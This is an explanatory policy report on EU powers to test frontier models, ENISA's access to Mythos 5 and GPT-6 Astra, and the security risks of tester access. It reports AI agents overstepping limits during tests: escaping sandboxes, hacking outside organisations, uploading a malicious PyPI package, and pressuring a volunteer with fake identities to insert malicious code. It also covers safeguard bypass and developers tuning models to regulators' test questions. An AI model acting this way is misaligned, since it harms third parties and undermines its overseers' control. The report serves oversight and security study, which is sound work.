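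Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a body of national representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

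The second ground could matter a great deal for a model like Mythos. It applies even if the documents are sufficient, and the words "in particular" suggest that it doesn't require an alert either. On a plain reading, the AI Office could go straight to testing if it suspected a serious enough danger.

The Commission can ask for access through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request has to state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing and safeguards. The Commission also has to adopt more detailed rules for evaluations.

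The article does not mention versions with the safeguards switched off. The phrase about technical means might cover them, but a developer could dispute that. Without such a version, an EU tester might measure only the filters.

It could also matter whether Mythos was on the European market. In July, only approved American organisations had Mythos 5, although Fable 5 was back in general use. After the Commission had its new powers, it declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

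Even when its legal authority is clear, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. The AI Office also has few staff, and The Next Web puts the team that began enforcement at 36 people. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Commission promised to fund a new EU capacity for evaluating models, but it expects that work to start only in 2027.

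### ENISA starts testing

On 10 September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, Regnier said that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA also had access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only a week earlier.

The talks were at first about Mythos Preview. By September Anthropic had released two newer versions, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and ENISA got access to Mythos 5. Anthropic declined to comment on the arrangement. It released Mythos 5.2 in November, which left ENISA two releases behind, as far as is publicly known.

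Techzine reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence. The agency could interpret that as permission to search European software for flaws, which is valuable but only partly measures how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands. A flaw the model finds for a defender is one it could have found for a criminal, but a proper measurement would also need attempts at whole attacks on a test network. The public accounts don't make clear whether the terms allow these. The Next Web reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing.

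### Consent or compulsion

The Next Web calls the arrangement voluntary, but also presents it as one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was designed to create. It cites Article 55 as the source of the power to examine models, although that article sets out the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. The power is in Article 92, which lets the Commission and the experts it appoints access models and does not name ENISA.

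Other details point to consent. Anthropic made its offer about two months before the Commission's powers took effect. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier crediting "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which would be an odd way to describe a legal order. The restriction to defensive use and the exclusion of Mythos 5.1 look like terms the two sides negotiated. The Commission has announced no request under Article 92, and such a request would have had to state its legal basis.

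The Act may still have helped. The Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, and a company that expects an order has a reason to reach an agreement first. But the same law applied to OpenAI, which had offered a model in May, when nobody could force it to. The companies' choices and the American restrictions on Mythos probably explain more of the difference between five months and one week.

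### Questions to the developers

The Commission first used its power to formally request information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. She wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The last question is useful for a regulator with no testing programme of its own, because the answer shows how far it can rely on other people's tests.

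The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also concerned events that summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the formal replies are also insufficient, the first ground for an Article 92 evaluation would be met.

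In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

ENISA could not have answered most of these questions by using Mythos 5. On 9 September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An ENISA tester might have discovered that the model was capable of this, but would have needed Anthropic's records to learn that it had already happened. A formal demand for documents is therefore the better way to investigate past incidents, provided the developer has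 complete records and answers honestly.

Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly.

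### No findings from ENISA yet

ENISA does not appear to have published any findings about Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence that European officials learned anything from three months of access that they couldn't have read in Anthropic's documents. ENISA may have learned a lot and shared it privately with governments. It would be right not to disclose unfixed flaws, but it could safely publish which version it tested, how many trials it ran and whether its results agreed with Anthropic's. The British institute published this kind of detail about Mythos Preview in the same month Anthropic announced the model.

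ENISA may also have lacked a suitable place to run harder tests. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are building a secure testing platform that they expect to finish by the end of 2026. The planned platform includes simulated environments and is meant to help operators in critical sectors such as health and energy. Tests there could eventually give a European hospital information that it can't get from the British ranges or Anthropic's card.

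### A regulator that has to ask

The Decoder argued in May that EU regulators depended on AI companies volunteering access, and that Europe's lack of frontier AI companies made this worse. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In November, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

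The Commission describes events more positively. Regnier said in May that they showed the EU "was right to pass the legislation". In September he told reporters that the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. The Commission can also point to real progress, since an EU agency that had started with no access gained access to two of the most capable cybersecurity models within a few months.

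In May the critics were right, because the Commission could only ask for access. Their complaint has been partly out of date since August, because the Commission can now compel access, at least on paper. Its choice to begin with questions is defensible while its evaluation capacity is still a year or so away. But an Article 92 request would settle several open questions, including whether a developer would comply quickly, whether the Commission could get a version without safeguards, and what would happen if Washington objected. Until the Commission makes such a request, ENISA will probably have to negotiate again for each new version of Mythos.

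## Security risks of giving officials access

Anthropic and the EU spent part of 2026 negotiating terms for secure access to Mythos. The security risks range from a thief copying the model to an official emailing one of its dangerous answers to a colleague. Hurel and colleagues, in a May 2026 paper for RUSI, list the main risks of letting outside testers use closed models and rate how much each type of access increases them.

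### Seven risks and an outcome

The table gives their ratings for sending prompts and for two kinds of access to a model's internals. The first seven rows are risks, and the last is an outcome those risks could lead to.

| Risk | What it means | Sending prompts | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
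| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one | Low | Medium | N/A |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a hidden trigger | N/A | N/A | High |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
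| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's password or key | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | A tester's access outlasts its permission, and someone exploits it | Medium | N/A | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

A person who can only send prompts can't alter the model, but they might still steal it in a sense by collecting enough answers to train an imitation. They can also search for wordings that get past its safeguards.

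Letting officials read a model's internals raises the theft risk rating to high, because they might copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The rating for accidental exposure rises from low to high, because one badly configured storage folder could reveal the weights to strangers. The rating for the risk that someone reconstructs the model's capabilities rises from low to medium.

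The rating for safety bypass is high for sending prompts to a model and medium for reading its internals. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and "medium" means that it helps. Seeing inside a model helps an attacker plan a more precise attack, but the attacker still has to send prompts to carry it out. Testers with white-box access can normally do both, so an official assessing their access should use the higher of the two ratings.

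It is harder to explain why access persistence doesn't apply to reading a model's internals. It would be a serious problem if someone could still view the weights after their contract ended. Perhaps the reasoning was that a thief who has copied the weights doesn't need to come back.

The ratings also don't measure damage. Bypassing a model's safeguards with prompts and stealing the model by reading its internals are both rated "high", even though a bypass lasts for one session and a theft can't be undone.

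Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and that sending prompts and seeing test results are the least risky overall. Access to a system's settings has no high ratings in their matrix, yet they don't name it among the least risky, so their conclusion must depend on more than a count of the ratings. The paper gives six types of access in its summary and seven in its text, while the full matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from test results.

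### The judgement behind the ratings

The paper draws on 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Some of them worked for AI developers, and Google supported the project. These ties may help explain why so many of the risks are losses to developers, though they don't make the ratings wrong.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from outside model testing. To illustrate access persistence, they describe a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public. The exposure was a configuration mistake rather than access that continued after permission ended, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it.

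The framework also excludes testing by government regulators and law enforcement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published a month later, treats governments' access as separate from independent evaluators' access. The ratings could be too high for governments, because they often have vetted staff and secure buildings, or too low, because foreign intelligence services have more reason to attack them.

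The matrix also has no row for models with their safeguards switched off. It puts a public chatbot in the same row as a version of Mythos that will attempt any attack it is given, because in both cases the tester only sends prompts. Switching off the safeguards removes the need to bypass them and makes weaponisation much easier, so a medium rating is probably too low for that version.

### Leaks of access so far

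The best-known misuse of restricted access in 2026 involved Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group who met in a private online chat channel had used the model regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. They got in through a contractor's environment, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor.

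The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems.

Anthropic had given the model to about 50 outside organisations. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking its access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

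1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A fifty-first organisation would raise this by only about 0.6 percentage points. The 1% figure is invented, but one more careful tester adds little to the risk when dozens of companies already have a model. A regulator with deeper access or weaker security than the others would add more.

Attackers have also targeted testers. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR researcher's key for sending prompts to models through software. In an August account of its security, METR (2026) reported that they used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had given METR for free. The key only worked on publicly available models, so nothing secret leaked. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily and nobody was receiving a bill.

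In May, a different campaign probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. The attackers may have wanted access to frontier models. Around the same time, an independent researcher found a flaw that could have exposed unpublished results in a database. The database was supposed to contain only material from ordinary models, but some output from sensitive ones had been included by accident. METR believes the attackers never found the flaw.

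The most complete loss among these cases began earlier, in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta didn't intend it, although whoever uploaded the files presumably acted deliberately.

Developers also leak information themselves. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, details of Mythos Preview became public in March because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that manages its website.

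None of these leaks came from a government tester. This is only weak evidence that giving officials access is safe, because companies disclose few such incidents and most governments have had little access to the models.

### When the model causes the incident

An AI model caused a serious incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the test and isolated the machines within about an hour.

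They then reviewed all 122 runs and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using invented identities to pressure a volunteer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that only people's alertness had prevented some.

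The rate of nine in 43 runs (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Some agents also found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

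Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during tests run by a private partner of Anthropic's. The partner had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

Hurel and colleagues recognise misbehaviour by the model as a risk, but they concentrate on human attackers and human mistakes. Within three months, the most serious incident at a government tester was a case of model misbehaviour. None of this required access to a model's internals. For agents that can act online, the tools and connections a tester gives them may matter more than how much of the model's internals the tester can see.

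### A login, a test script and a visit

Because the framework leaves officials out, applying it to them is a matter of inference.

Giving a legislator's office an ordinary commercial account adds almost nothing to the risk that someone will copy the model or get around its safeguards, because any other customer could try the same things. A stolen password is a more realistic problem. It could expose the office's past conversations, which might include a draft bill or a constituent's medical history. Staff could also spread a dangerous answer by accident, for example by forwarding it to colleagues as proof that the model gave it. They could avoid this by recording only the request and the fact that the model complied.

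An account with the model's safeguards removed would give the office a tool that criminals want, probably with no security staff to protect it. The office would also gain little, since few legislators can tell whether an exploit works. A supervised demonstration, like those held in Congress with altered open models, is a safer way to show that a model will answer harmful requests.

A regulator that runs tests through an interface keeps its access keys in scripts. If someone stole a key, their traffic could be hard to distinguish from thousands of legitimate prompts, as METR found. The regulator also accumulates harmful material in its files. In Anthropic's test of 610 cyber requests, Opus 5.5 refused 81%, so a regulator that repeated the test would store about 116 answers that were not refusals. If the tests involve agents, the regulator also needs to control what those agents can access.

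Specialists who examine a model's internals on the developer's premises have the type of access with the highest risk ratings in the matrix for theft and accidental exposure. But the weights can stay in the building, so a stolen password alone would be much less useful to an outsider. The main dangers are then a dishonest visitor, a smuggled device, and careless notes. The developer can also easily watch the specialists work, which creates a problem for the specialists.

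### Hiding the questions from the developer

When officials test a model on the developer's servers, the developer can usually see their prompts and could then train the next version to do well on them.

None of the incidents above involved a developer training a model on a regulator's prompts, but this could happen without any intent to cheat. The prompts might get into training data because they are good examples of harmful requests. Suppose a model answers 60 of a regulator's 100 questions correctly, and the developer then trains it on 20 of the 100. If it now gets all 20 right and still gets 60% of the other 80, it scores 68. The regulator sees an eight-point improvement, though the model is no better at anything else.

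Officials can check whether a model has been tuned to their test questions by keeping some questions back. If it scores 75% on 100 old questions and 60% on 100 equally hard new ones, the gap is unlikely to be luck, because chance would produce one that large only about once in 40 comparisons. A gap between 65% and 60% would appear by chance almost half the time. New questions can therefore reveal heavy tuning but not slight tuning, and experts need time to write them.

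Developers need to know about a weakness to fix it, so complete secrecy would be a mistake. A regulator could describe the weakness and share a few examples, then use questions the developer has not seen to test whether the fix works beyond those examples.

The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend could make the problem worse, because they would let developers study testers' questions. They recommend logging and reviewing sessions, and having developers check the pattern of a tester's queries for signs of copying. Their contract terms would forbid testers from collecting answers to train an imitation of the model. Regulators should also ask for a ban on developers training on testers' questions, which Hurel and colleagues don't suggest.

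Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a business service from Anthropic that might help. It combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, so the company does not keep the customer's data. A regulator could ask for similar terms but would still have to trust the company to apply them.

The model may also identify who is testing it. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide its own identity. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. From a transcript containing such details, the developer could learn what else the testers have been doing.

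### Protections and their costs

Many of the standard protections limit outsiders to the minimum access sufficient for their work, as Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed for researchers in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. An official who only needs to send prompts shouldn't have an account that shows anything more.

Accounts that expire automatically are the cheapest protection. If METR's stolen key had stopped working after a week, the thieves would have used about $200,000 of credits instead of $600,000, assuming steady use. This would have worked only if nobody had put the replacement key on the same compromised machine. However, an account can expire during a long test, so someone has to be available to renew it.

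Logs help investigators find out what happened, but only if they are complete and someone searches them properly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. Only while gathering material for METR, it noticed that it had missed some transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

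Live monitoring can limit the damage sooner. The agents in the British test began misbehaving on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise an alert until three days later. The AI Security Institute promised monitoring designed for its tests, tighter controls on internet access and a review of how it designs the tests. It needed about two months, several teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to make these changes.

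*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance from November, recommends using short-lived credentials, limiting permissions and practising how to shut a test down. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. The British incident supports this warning, though the institute had not told its agents to leave real people alone.

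A supervised room prevents copying more directly, since officials use the developer's machines and leave with only the notes both sides have agreed on. These restrictions also slow the work, because testers can't easily bring their own tools and may have to show the developer's engineers a script if it fails. Some controls can work without a special room. METR (2026) wrote in February 2026 that its staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and can read transcripts only from models they have permission to use. The researcher whose key was stolen a month later had put it on a personal machine outside this system.

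Secure enclaves could, in principle, let a tester evaluate a model without holding it and without showing the developer the test questions. An enclave is a part of a computer that keeps programs and data hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer and the tester first use proof from the hardware to check exactly which program will run. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, and the tester supplies the encrypted questions. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both agreed in advance to share.

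Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to protect against theft and accidental exposure, but give no example of an evaluation that used one. Attackers can sometimes infer an enclave's secrets from the way its hardware behaves. Both sides also need experts to inspect the program. A tester who gets only a score can't read a strange answer and follow it up, but releasing the full answers would expose the hazardous ones. An enclave would therefore suit a specialist with thousands of fixed questions, but not a legislator who wants to see how a model responds.

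### Reports can leak too

Officials who ask for a full written report instead of access still have sensitive information to protect. In the matrix, test data and results have the same high rating for accidental exposure as reading a model's internals. An unredacted report may describe which attacks got past the safeguards, or which misuse worries the developer most. The EU's confidential Model Reports contain samples from the tests, so the AI Office needs good security for its files even if it never logs in to a model.

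Redacting a report reduces the security risk, but readers then don't know what the developer removed or why. For a March 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. This gave the public a second opinion on the redactions, but it also meant that one more organisation held the full text.

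Developers can also reserve the right to veto or redact an outside review, as Anthropic did with the one by Jurkovic and colleagues. A developer can use a right that broad to withhold dangerous details, but could just as easily use it to withhold embarrassing ones. A regulator could offer a narrower clause that lets the developer remove only hazardous details and trade secrets, and lets the reviewer publish how much the developer removed and on which of the two grounds.
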